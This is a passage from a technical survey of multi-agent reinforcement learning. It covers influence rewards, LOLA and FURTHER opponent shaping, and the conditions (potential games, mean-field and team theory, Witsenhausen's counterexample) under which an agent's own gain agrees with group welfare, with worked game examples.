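Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative, but argue that this is not a problem when agents influence each other through messages. In one of their experiments, only the part of the agent that sent messages received the influence reward. The part that acted learned from the environment's rewards alone, so a listener could ignore useless messages. This argument assumes that the listener has had time to learn which messages are useful, and Jaques and colleagues note that lying might be advantageous in one-off encounters. The argument also covers only the listener.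 In a game where agents can exhaust the apples, a message that helps one agent find more of them may harm everyone else.

The reward was tested with five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left. The table gives the final collective reward.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequality-averse agents (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
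| Influence reward, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than standard learners in both games, but none beat the inequality-averse agents in both. Each result comes from five training runs with the best settings found in a search. In Harvest, the researchers left out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the group's total.

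The influence reward probably helped in these games because the agents had something useful to tell one another. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going to an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a simpler test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped. Standard learners never opened it after training, while agents with the influence reward did in 88% of runs. But the reward is for changing the other agent's behaviour, whether or not the change helps that agent, so an agent could also be rewarded for locking a free agent in the box.

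Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's, so each agent's objective directly included its effect on the others' returns. The best fraction was 0.85. Collective reward rose in both games, but it was shared very unequally. In Cleanup, at least one agent received zero or negative reward in every solution with a collective reward above 20.

### Influence on how others learn

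So far the other agents' policies have been fixed. If the others are learning, agent i's current behaviour also affects their later policies. Suppose agent 2's parameters θ_2 depend on agent 1's parameters θ_1. The effect of θ_1 on agent 2's return then has two parts, the direct influence ∇_1 J_2 and an indirect effect through the change in θ_2. The effect of θ_1 on agent 1's own return also has an indirect part, so even a selfish agent has a reason to take the others' learning into account.

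Foerster and colleagues built this into a learning rule called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one ordinary learning step, Δθ_2 = η∇_2 J_2, where η is the step size. It then tries to maximise its own return after that step, which is approximately J_1 + (Δθ_2)ᵀ∇_2 J_1. Differentiating Δθ_2 with respect to θ_1 gives the update direction

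∇_1 J_1 + η(∇_2 J_1)ᵀ∇_1∇_2 J_2.

The factor ∇_2 J_1 is agent 2's influence on agent 1's return. The factor ∇_1∇_2 J_2 describes how agent 1's policy changes what agent 2 has an incentive to learn. Together they push agent 1 towards policies that teach agent 2 to benefit agent 1. Like an independent learner, agent 1 still leaves out the term for its own influence on agent 2's return.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player remembers the previous round. The table gives the average reward per round when the learners could calculate their gradients exactly.

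| Pair | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 | −1.99 | −3.98 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 | −2.08 |

Independent learners almost always defected. In 81% of runs, two LOLA agents learned a tit-for-tat style of play, where a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Defecting against such a player makes it defect in the next round, so cooperating earns a higher return. When only one player used LOLA, both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent gained more.

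LOLA can work only if the agents can respond to each other. On the circular canal, if neither user can see the water, a user who switches from careful to fast work gains 10 whatever the other does. One user's policy doesn't affect the other's incentives, so ∇_1∇_2 J_2 is zero and LOLA is the same as independent learning. If the users can see their water, each can react to the other's past behaviour, and LOLA's correction can be nonzero. On the river the correction is always zero, because the downstream user has nothing to learn.

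In the Coin Game, where policies are neural networks, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour when each agent had access to the other's parameters. When agents had to infer those parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for agents that pick up coins indiscriminately.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can learn socially optimal behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This result does not hold in every game. LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when both agents use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a game in which two LOLA agents each push ahead, expecting the other to give way, and both end up worse off.

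*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) explains that a LOLA agent could also anticipate the other agent's next learning step without trying to change it. Foerster and colleagues dropped the part of the gradient that accounts for this anticipation. *Stable Opponent Shaping* restores it and, when necessary, weakens the part used to influence the other agent's learning.

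### Steering others towards an equilibrium

While LOLA looks one learning step ahead, *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) considers the long-run outcome of all agents' learning. Its model, the active Markov game, adds a rule for how each agent updates its policy after every step. Its algorithm, FURTHER, learns a model of the other agents' updates from their behaviour, then maximises the agent's long-run average reward. Rewards during any finite learning period do not affect this average, so the agent can accept losses for as long as it takes to change the others' policies.

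In one test, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the rewards are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. The first player was the FURTHER agent, and the second was a simple learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the other player switched to Bach. From then on, the FURTHER agent earned 2 per round and the other player earned 1. If the FURTHER agent had chosen Stravinsky from the start, it would have earned 1 and the other player 2, for the same total of 3 per round.

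With discounting, this strategy lowers welfare. If γ = 0.9 and the other player gives up after six rounds, the FURTHER agent's return is 10.6, compared with 10 for giving in immediately, so it gains by holding out. The other player's return falls from 20 to 5.3, and welfare falls by 14.1.

Kim and colleagues call methods that maximise discounted returns "myopic", and in their test one such method often settled for Stravinsky when Bach would have given it a higher reward. But if the agent's objective is its discounted return, settling may be the right choice. At γ = 0.9, holding out for Bach gives a higher return only if the other player gives in within six rounds.

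Whether steering others helps the group depends on the game. In a coordination game where each player gets 4 in one equilibrium and 8 in the other, pairs of FURTHER agents consistently reached the better one, while the other methods sometimes got stuck in the worse one. In matching pennies, the two rewards always add up to 92, so any gain for FURTHER was an equal loss for the other player.

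## When a gain for oneself is also a gain in welfare

When an agent changes its policy, welfare changes by the agent's own gain plus the influence term. The table lists four conditions under which own gain and welfare agree. Each condition must hold for every agent i and for all policies π_-i of the others, and each implies the ones below it.

| Condition | When agent i changes its policy | Influence term |
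|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | ΔJ_i = ΔW | Always 0 |
| Proportional gains | ΔJ_i = c_i ΔW, with a fixed c_i > 0 | A fixed multiple of own gain, (1/c_i − 1)ΔJ_i |
| Same sign | ΔJ_i > 0 exactly when ΔW > 0 | Never cancels or outweighs own gain |
| Same best responses | The policies that maximise J_i, given π_-i, are those that maximise W | May outweigh own gain in changes that don't reach a best response |

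### Equal gains

Own gain equals welfare gain for every deviation exactly when the others' summed return does not depend on π_i. In that case we can write the sum as a function h_i of the others' policies alone, so

J_i(π) = W(π) − h_i(π_-i).

Conversely, if every agent's return has this form, a deviation by agent i leaves h_i unchanged, so J_i and W change by the same amount.

With two agents, "the others" are a single agent, so the condition means that neither agent affects the other's return. With three or more, the effects on different agents can cancel. Suppose a gatekeeper sends water to one of two farms at each step. The farm with water earns 4, the other earns 0, and neither has any choices. The gatekeeper earns 3 for turning the gate left and 2 for turning it right. With γ = 0.9, switching from always right to always left raises the gatekeeper's return by 10. The left farm gains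 40 and the right farm loses 40, so welfare also rises by 10. This cancellation depends on the units of each farm's rewards. If we doubled the left farm's rewards, the same switch would have an influence of +40 on the farms' total return.

Equal gains also restrict what the agents can achieve together. Adding up the formula for J_i over all n agents gives W = nW − Σ_i h_i(π_-i), and so

(n − 1)W(π) = Σ_i h_i(π_-i).

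Welfare is therefore a sum of terms, each unaffected by at least one agent's policy. If three people can move a piano only when all three lift, and moving it is the only source of reward, welfare does not have this form. So no division of the reward among the three can ensure that whenever one of them changes policy, that person's own gain equals the gain in welfare.

### Proportional gains

If all n agents receive the same reward, W = nJ_i, so each agent's own gain is 1/n of the welfare gain. When both rescuers from the earlier example always enter the right-hand door, each averages 0. If one switches to the left-hand door, each gets −20, so the deviator loses 20 and welfare falls by 40. An agent's gain is also proportional to the welfare gain when shares are unequal but fixed. For example, an agent that always receives 70% of the total reward has c_i = 0.7.

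The fraction can be larger than 1, in which case the agent harms the others by less than it gains. Suppose dirty water reduces the downstream river user's reward by only 1 per step instead of 4. Each step of fast work then adds 1 to the upstream return and subtracts γ = 0.9 from the downstream return, so welfare always changes by a tenth of the upstream user's gain. Switching from always careful to always fast adds 10 upstream, subtracts 9 downstream and raises welfare from 60 to 61. In the original river example, where dirty water reduces the downstream reward by 4, gains are proportional only if γ is below 1/4.

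### Gains with the same sign

Suppose a grower decides at each step whether to water a field, which earns the grower 1. A neighbour decides whether to plant beside it. Planting earns the neighbour 3 if the field is watered and 1 if it is dry, and doesn't affect the grower's reward. Neither sees what the other does. Watering raises welfare by 1 if the neighbour isn't planting and by 3 if the neighbour is. The grower's gain is all of the welfare gain in the first case and a third of it in the second, but the two always have the same sign.

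This example is typical. If own gain and welfare gain always have the same sign, then for any fixed policies of the others one is a fixed positive multiple of the other. To see why, fix π_-i and consider three policies of agent i, where the middle one gives it a return between those of the other two. The agent could instead toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of the two outer policies, with the weight chosen to give the same expected return as the middle policy. Since switching between the coin toss and the middle policy gains the agent nothing, it must leave welfare unchanged too. But the coin toss averages welfare as well as the agent's return, so all three policies lie on one straight line when we plot W against J_i. The slope of the line is positive and may depend on π_-i. (An agent that can remember its history can imitate such a coin toss by randomising step by step. A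 memoryless agent may not be able to, so the argument does not cover it.)

For independent learners, this means that each agent's gradient ∇_i J_i points in the same direction as ∇_i W, although its length may differ.

The condition has to hold for every policy the other agents might follow, including strange ones. If the neighbour could see the field and planted only beside dry ground, the grower would gain 1 by watering the field and the neighbour would lose 1, so welfare would not rise.

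### The same best responses

Suppose the upstream river user has a third option, recycling, which earns 5 per step and leaves the water clean. Always recycling gives the upstream user a return of 50 and the downstream user 40. It is the upstream user's only best response and also maximises welfare, at 90. But switching from careful to fast work still raises the upstream return by 10 and lowers welfare by 26, so an agent that has not yet discovered recycling would learn to work fast.

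### A welfare maximiser is a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the joint policy π* maximises W, and gains have the same sign, which includes equal and proportional gains. If an agent could raise its own return by deviating from π*, the deviation would also raise W, which is impossible, so π* is a Nash equilibrium. The weakest condition is also sufficient for this result, because each agent's policy in π* maximises W given the others' policies and is therefore a best response.

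The proof assumes that W has a maximum and that we maximise it over the same policies that the agents may choose from. If π* is only the best memoryless joint policy, an agent with memory might gain by deviating. However, the conditions need to hold only for deviations from π*.

The proof fails for zero-sum games because a player's own gain never changes W. All joint policies in such games maximise welfare, but most are not equilibria.

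A joint policy with nearly maximal welfare can still be far from equilibrium. If its welfare is within ε of the maximum, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating when gains are equal, but agent i may gain up to c_i ε when gains are proportional. In the river example with mild pollution, c_i is 10 for the upstream user. Always working carefully gives welfare only 1 below the maximum, but the upstream user can gain 10 by deviating.

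The converse of the theorem is false, since even agents with a shared reward can have equilibria with low welfare.

### Agents that do not affect one another

The simplest way to guarantee equal gains is to separate the agents completely. Suppose the state consists of one part s_i for each agent, and

- agent i's reward is R_i(s_i, a_i), so it depends only on that agent's own state and action;
- the transition function is a product of factors T_i(s_i′ | s_i, a_i), one for each agent;
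- the observation function is a product of factors Z_i(o_i | s_i′, a_i).

Apart from the starting distribution, the probability of any course of events is then a product of factors that each belong to one agent. To find the probability of agent i's own history, we sum over everything that could happen to the other agents, starting from the last step. Each of their factors sums to 1 and drops out. The only policy left is π_i, so J_i depends on π_i alone.

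Welfare is then J_1(π_1) + … + J_n(π_n), and we can maximise it by maximising each term separately. Every Nash equilibrium therefore achieves maximal welfare, which also equals ideal welfare. The agents' starting states may be correlated, and the agents may all experience the same weather, as long as none of them can affect it.

If any of the three kinds of independence fails, agents can influence one another, as they do through rewards in the Coin Game, through transitions on the river and through observations in the signalling example. Independence is sufficient for equal gains but not necessary, since the gatekeeper has equal gains even though it greatly affects both farms.

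### Markov potential games

In many games, agents' incentives follow a common function other than welfare. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a potential function Φ that satisfies

J_i(π′_i, π_-i) − J_i(π_i, π_-i) = Φ(π′_i, π_-i) − Φ(π_i, π_-i)

for every agent, every deviation and every starting state. They assume that all agents see the state and act on it alone. An equivalent definition is that J_i(π) = Φ(π) + U_i(π_-i), where agent i cannot affect U_i. Equal gains are the special case in which W itself is a potential. Leonardos and colleagues also define weighted and ordinal versions, which correspond to proportional gains and gains with the same sign when the potential is W.

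A joint policy that maximises Φ from every starting state is a Nash equilibrium, as Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, but it may have low welfare. Suppose four fishers each choose between a bay and the open sea. Each fisher at sea always receives 3, and each fisher in the bay receives 10 − 2k when k fishers are there. This is a congestion game, where the value of a resource depends on how many agents use it. To calculate its potential, imagine that the fishers in the bay arrive one at a time, add up what each receives on arrival, and then add 3 for each fisher at sea. Any fisher who switches can be treated as the last to arrive, so the switch changes the potential by the same amount as that fisher's reward.

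| Fishers in the bay | Reward of each one there | Welfare | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | **18** | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 | **21** |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

When two fishers are in the bay, a third gains 1 by joining them, and the potential also rises by 1. But the first two lose 2 each, so welfare falls by 3, from 18 to 15. The potential reflects the third fisher's gain but not the others' losses. With three in the bay, nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each fisher goes to the bay with probability 5/6 and expects a payoff of 3 whether they go or not, and total expected welfare is 12.

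The circular canal is a more extreme case when neither user can see the water. Each time a user switches to fast work, that user gains 10 and the potential rises by the same amount.

| Canal users | Potential, relative to both careful | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Both always careful | 0 | 120 |
| One careful, one fast | 10 | 94 |
| Both always fast | 20 | 68 |

Here the potential ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to welfare, so a game can be both a potential game and a prisoner's dilemma.

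Potential games are popular in multi-agent learning because independent learners can find their equilibria. Since ∇_i J_i = ∇_i Φ, agents that each follow their own gradient together perform gradient ascent on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, the agents reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, within a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². When the agents estimate their gradients from samples, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶.

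Later work improved these results. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that does not explicitly depend on the number of states. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) reduces the growth with the number of agents from n to √n. The learners studied by Maheshwari and colleagues see only the state and their own actions and rewards, and need not know that other agents exist.

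All of these guarantees are about reaching equilibrium, so on the canal they would reliably lead the users to the worst outcome in the table. Leonardos and colleagues left open the question of the price of anarchy in Markov potential games.

### Why a potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game is not necessarily a potential game, even if the rewards in each state form a one-step potential game. Leonardos and colleagues show that the two classes are different. Ding and colleagues warn that some papers use the name "Markov potential game" for games defined state by state.

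In their first example, agent A receives 2 at every step in state 0 and agent B receives 2 at every step in state 1. Rewards depend only on the state, so each one-step game trivially has a potential. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state stays the same if their choices match and switches if they differ. In state 0, A wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ, and the reverse is true in state 1. If both play fixed actions, one of them can always gain by changing, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium.

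A Markov potential game always has a deterministic equilibrium. To prove this, we start from a joint policy that maximises Φ. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Switching agent 1 to that policy cannot lower Φ, so the new joint policy also maximises Φ. Repeating this for each agent gives a deterministic joint policy that maximises Φ and is therefore an equilibrium. A and B's game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it has no potential. Its total reward is 2 at every step, so the agents are playing a constant-sum game over which state to be in.

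A second example shows that the agents' interests need not conflict. Two agents play a coordination game that continues while both choose action 0, and otherwise moves permanently to another state. In a one-step potential game, each agent's reward is a common term plus a term that depends only on the other's action. The second term doesn't affect the agent's choice within one step. But if the agents choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, the expected discounted time in the first state is 1/(1 − γpq), which multiplies both terms. At γ = 0.9, it ranges from 1 to 10. Each agent can therefore change how long it collects the second term, and the game has no exact potential.

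The river has the same problem with respect to welfare. In both states' one-step games, an agent's own gain equals the gain in welfare, because all the harm comes through the next state. The full game is still a potential game, because only one agent has any choices and its return can serve as Φ, but welfare is not a potential.

Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions under which a potential in every state does extend to the whole game. The first is that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions. The agents then cannot control how long they spend in each state, so the discounted sum of the one-step potentials is a potential for the whole game. By the same argument, the whole game has equal gains if nobody can affect the transitions, everyone acts on the state alone, and no agent's action changes the others' summed reward in any state. The second condition allows actions to affect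 transitions, but requires that no agent can change the discounted total of its own extra terms. Shared-reward games satisfy it because they have no extra terms.

A game can also have a potential overall without having one in every state. In a third example, two agents play a constant-sum game, and at the next step each receives the other's first-step reward divided by γ. Each agent's discounted total is therefore the sum of the two first-step rewards. If the first step is matching pennies and γ = 0.9, the winner gets 1 and then −1.11, so the winner and loser both have a discounted total of 0.

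### Near-potential games

Most Markov games have no exact potential. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, therefore allow an error. In their definition, α is the smallest number for which some function Φ satisfies

|ΔJ_i − ΔΦ| ≤ α

for every agent and every deviation. Every finite Markov game has such an α, since even a constant Φ gives a finite error, and α = 0 for a Markov potential game. If π maximises Φ, any deviation has ΔΦ ≤ 0, so the deviator gains at most α. A maximiser of Φ is therefore an α-Nash equilibrium.

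We can use W as the approximate potential, and the error is then the size of the influence term. If no agent can change the others' summed return by more than α, then a joint policy that maximises welfare is an α-Nash equilibrium. For the original river, this gives a bound of 36 on what an agent can gain by deviating, although the upstream user can gain only 10 by abandoning careful work.

α is more useful the smaller it is relative to the returns. Guo and colleagues consider games in which each agent's reward is a shared reward plus a private part no larger than κ, and prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the bound is 20, which is of little use if rewards are about 1 and returns about 10. Their numerical estimates of α grow much more slowly with γ than this bound does. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. An agent's return differs from the shared return by the discounted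 sum of its private rewards, which lies between −κ/(1 − γ) and κ/(1 − γ). Changing policy can therefore change this difference by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the example.

For congestion games with changing states, the bound on α falls as the number of agents rises, provided transition probabilities vary smoothly with how heavily agents use each resource. This is because each agent then has less effect on the next state. The game comes closer to having a potential, but that potential differs from welfare in the same way as in the fishing example.

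Even when α is tiny, welfare can depend on which equilibrium the players reach. In *Asymmetric Network Games*, Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025) simulated one-step games in which 100 players are linked in a network and α is proportional to how asymmetric the links are. The links were nearly symmetric, so α averaged only 0.000078. Two learning rules with stopping conditions based on α both reached approximate equilibria in all 100 trials. But average welfare was 1,325 under one rule and 1,269 under the other, so they often reached different equilibria.

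### Large populations

In a large population, one agent usually has little effect on any other, but the number of agents affected grows as the effect on each one shrinks. The total effect can therefore remain large enough that self-interest doesn't serve the group.

Suppose n users share a lake. Working fast for one step earns a user a reward of 1 but pollutes the lake, which lowers everyone's reward at that step, including the user's own, by 4/n.

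| Users | Own gain from fast work | Influence on each other user | Influence on all others | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −3.6 | −3 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −3.96 | −3 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | −0.004 | −3.996 | −3 |

The effect on each of the other n − 1 users shrinks like 1/n, so the total effect on them approaches −4 as n grows. The change in welfare is always −3. With two or three users, each bears enough of the damage to prefer careful work, so a user's own gain and the welfare gain have the same sign. With more than four, every user prefers fast work, so adding users makes the conflict worse here.

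The same thing happens whenever rewards depend smoothly on the population average. If one agent raises its action by a small amount δ, the average rises by δ/n. Each other agent's reward changes by about δ/n times its sensitivity to the average, and these n − 1 changes add up to about δ times the mean sensitivity. The total vanishes in a large population only if the sensitivities average to zero or each effect shrinks faster than 1/n.

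The remaining influence may be positive. In the games of Rokade and colleagues, a player choosing an effort a_i receives

−a_i²/2 + β_i a_i + γ a_i Σ_j G_ij a_j,

where β_i is the direct benefit of effort, G_ij is the strength of player j's effect on player i, and γ here is the strength of all interactions, not a discount factor. If the links are symmetric, the game has a potential, which is the same as welfare except that it counts the interaction term at half weight. The interaction between two players benefits both of them, but each considers only its own share.

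With β_i = 1, γ = 1/4 and G_ij = 1/n for every pair, the equilibrium effort in a large population is 1/(1 − γ) = 4/3, while the best effort for the group is 1/(1 − 2γ) = 2. Welfare per player is 8/9 at equilibrium and 1 at the optimum, so the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.125. Rokade and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this ratio, both well above its true value here. The first depends only on γ and equals 13.5 in this example. The second is sharper, uses the network's eigenvalues, and is about 4.

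A mean-field game is a model of a large population in which each agent responds to the average and ignores its own effect on it. At a mean-field equilibrium, the agents' choices produce the average that they were responding to. Li, Zhang and Zhao (2016), in *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*, asked when such an equilibrium is socially optimal. In their model, agent i minimises a cost of the form

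V_i + F(m)x_i + G(m),

where V_i is its private cost, x_i is its state, m is the average state and G(m) is a cost that depends only on the average. In one interpretation, x_i is a quantity that the agent buys and F(m) is the price. They report that if F is increasing, any mean-field equilibrium also solves a convex welfare problem.

However, Li and colleagues' planner minimises the private costs plus φ(m), the cost to the whole system of the average state m, so welfare is not defined as the sum of the agents' costs. An agent that treats the price as given chooses x_i so that the slope of V_i is −F(m). The planner chooses x_i so that this slope is −φ′(m)/n, because raising one agent's x_i by a unit raises the average by 1/n. The two problems have the same solution if φ′(m) = nF(m), meaning that the price equals the marginal cost to the system. If F is increasing, φ is then convex, so the solution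 is a minimum.

The equilibrium minimises the agents' own total cost only if the influence that remains in a large population, F′(m)m + G′(m), is also zero. Suppose each electricity consumer wants 10 units and bears a discomfort cost of (x_i − 10)²/2. Let the price be m, the production cost m²/2 per consumer, and G zero.

| Units per consumer | Discomfort | Payment | Consumers' cost | Discomfort plus production cost |
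|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (equilibrium) | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | **25** |
| 3.33 | 22.2 | 11.1 | **33.3** | 27.8 |

If welfare includes only the consumers, they use too much at equilibrium because each one's purchases raise the price for the others. If welfare also includes the producer, the payments cancel and the equilibrium is optimal.

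## Why agents with aligned incentives can still miss the optimum

Agents that share a reward can have equilibria far worse than the best one. Suppose two agents each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

If both agents choose B, they are in equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would get 0 instead of 2. In another equilibrium, each agent chooses A with probability 1/6. Either choice then earns 1.67 on average, so the price of anarchy (the worst equilibrium's welfare divided by maximal welfare) is 1/6.

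Independent learners may end up at A or B. If the agents choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 10pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). The first agent's gradient is 12q − 2, so it moves towards A only if q is above 1/6. With exact gradients and small steps, both agents learn A if p + q starts above 1/3 and B if it starts below. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, about 1 in 18 starts leads to B. If each agent lost 20 for a mismatch instead of getting 0, about 36% of starts would lead to B, even though the agents' interests would still be identical.

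Agents that know the whole game can also fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents receive a shared reward of 10 if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. If each agent works out the best joint action separately, one may plan for both to choose A while the other plans for both to choose B, and they get 0. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a shared-reward game as one decision over joint actions gives the correct maximum reward but loses the information about which optimal joint action each agent will select.

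### Person-by-person and team optimality

Team theory, developed by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, studies agents that share one objective but have different information. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) summarises its main distinction. A set of decision rules is "person-by-person satisfactory" if no member can improve the team's expected result by changing their own rule alone. It is optimal if no other set of rules gives a better result. The person-by-person satisfactory sets are the Nash equilibria of the shared-reward game. In the table, both agents choosing B is person-by-person satisfactory but not optimal.

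Radner found conditions under which individual and collective optimisation coincide. They apply to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes, and the actions must be quantities that can be averaged. As stated in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), the theorem requires the team's cost to be convex and differentiable in the members' actions for almost every state of the world. If the team maximises a reward instead, the reward must be concave and differentiable. Radner also needed a technical finiteness condition, which Krainak and colleagues later relaxed.

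If no member can gain by changing only their own rule, no individual change raises the expected reward to first order. Because the reward is differentiable, the first-order effect of a joint change is the sum of the effects of the individual changes, so no joint change raises the expected reward to first order either. Averaging two sets of rules averages the actions, so the expected reward is concave in the rules. A concave function is at its maximum wherever no change raises it to first order, so the members' rules maximise the expected reward.

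For example, suppose two operators adjust their pumps by a_1 and a_2 to meet a change in demand θ, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each reads θ with independent normal noise of variance 1, and they share the reward −(a_1 + a_2 − θ)². An operator who reads y expects both θ and the other's reading to be y/2. If the other operator adjusts by k times their reading, the best response is y/2 − ky/2. This equals ky when k = 1/3, so neither operator can improve alone if both use that value. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules is better. The average loss is 1/3, the same as for a planner who sees both readings.

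The A-or-B game fails the condition. Its expected reward is linear in each agent's probability of choosing A, but if both agents use the same probability p, the expected reward is 12p² − 4p + 2. As p rises from 0 to 1, this falls from 2 to 1.67 and then rises to 10. If both agents are choosing B, they would have to make a large change together to benefit.

If the shared reward is concave but not differentiable, an equilibrium can still be suboptimal. Suppose two people lift a table and their reward is the height of its lower end, min(a_1, a_2). This function is concave, but leaving the table on the floor is an equilibrium, because neither person can raise the lower end alone.

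*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) extends the theorem to static teams whose expected cost, given all the members' observations combined, is convex, so the reward doesn't have to be concave in every state of the world.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In a Markov game, one agent's action often changes what another agent observes. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that when this happens, policies can be person-by-person optimal, meaning no agent can lower the shared cost by changing only its own policy, without being optimal for the team, even when the cost is convex in the actions.

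His problem starts with a random number x_0, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x_0 and changes it to x_1, at a cost of k²(x_1 − x_0)². The second controller sees x_1 plus normal noise of variance 1 and estimates x_1, at a cost equal to the squared error. Both controllers want to minimise the expected total cost.

If one controller uses a linear rule, the other's best response is also linear, so the best linear pair is person-by-person optimal. With σ = 5 and k = 0.2, this pair has a loss of 0.96.

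In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive x_0 to σ and every negative x_0 to −σ. The second controller then only has to distinguish 5 from −5, which the noise rarely makes difficult. The expected cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from the first controller's changes. But neither controller can lower the cost by abandoning the linear pair alone, so they must switch together.

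The first controller's action is also a signal to the second. Averaging two rules that each round x_0 to widely spaced values can produce values that are closer together, and so harder to tell apart through the noise. The expected cost is therefore not convex in the rules, and the proof of Radner's theorem no longer works.

Linear rules can still be optimal in some problems where actions affect observations. Varaiya reports that they are optimal for linear systems with normal noise and quadratic costs if, whenever one member's action affects another's observation, the other member also knows everything the first one knew. Witsenhausen's problem does not meet this condition because the second controller does not know x_0, which the first controller knows.

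Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find it. In an October 2026 preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li claim to have found exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they always are. If σ = 5, they are optimal only when k is at least about 1.98, almost ten times Witsenhausen's value of k. Below the boundary, according to the proof, the first controller's optimal rule cannot be written as any finite combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. In a numerical search over 192 parameter pairs, nonlinear rules did better in 39 cases, all below the boundary.

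*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) expresses person-by-person optimality in this problem as two coupled integral equations and solves them numerically. A solution still has to be compared with others, because the best linear pair of strategies is person-by-person optimal even when a nonlinear pair does better.

The difficulty also arises without normal noise. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, study one variant with bounded noise and another with an adversarial disturbance. In both, rules that round to a set of fixed values can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. They also argue that the core difficulty remains when the controllers have a separate communication channel.

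Even when the agents have a complete model of the problem, the best joint policy can be hard to calculate. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard.

### The cost of partial observation

Even without any failure of coordination, agents can also fall short of what a fully informed planner could achieve. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and only agent 1 sees the result. Each agent then names heads or tails. Both get 1 if they both name the side that came up, and otherwise both get 0.

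Agent 1 should name the side it sees. Agent 2 can only guess, so each agent earns 1/2 on average, and no pair of separate policies does better. A planner who saw the coin and chose for both agents would earn each of them 1. The agents have no conflict of interest, and no equilibrium is worse than another, since all of them give 1/2.

| Each agent's average reward | Fully informed planner | Best separate policies | Worst equilibrium |
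|---|---|---|---|
| A-or-B game | 10 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Coin game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the A-or-B game, the whole shortfall comes from poor coordination. In the coin game, it comes entirely from missing information.

The loss from missing information depends on how long the information stays missing. With a new coin toss at every step and γ = 0.9, each agent's best return is 5, compared with 10 under the planner. If a single toss applies to the whole game and the agents can see their rewards, agent 2 learns the result from the first reward. The best return is then 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

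Maximal welfare should therefore be defined as the highest W among joint policies in which each agent acts only on its own history. If we used the informed planner as the benchmark instead, the price of anarchy in the coin game would be 1/2. That would suggest a problem with the agents' incentives or coordination, even though the loss arises because agent 2 can't see the coin, which no change to the rewards could fix.

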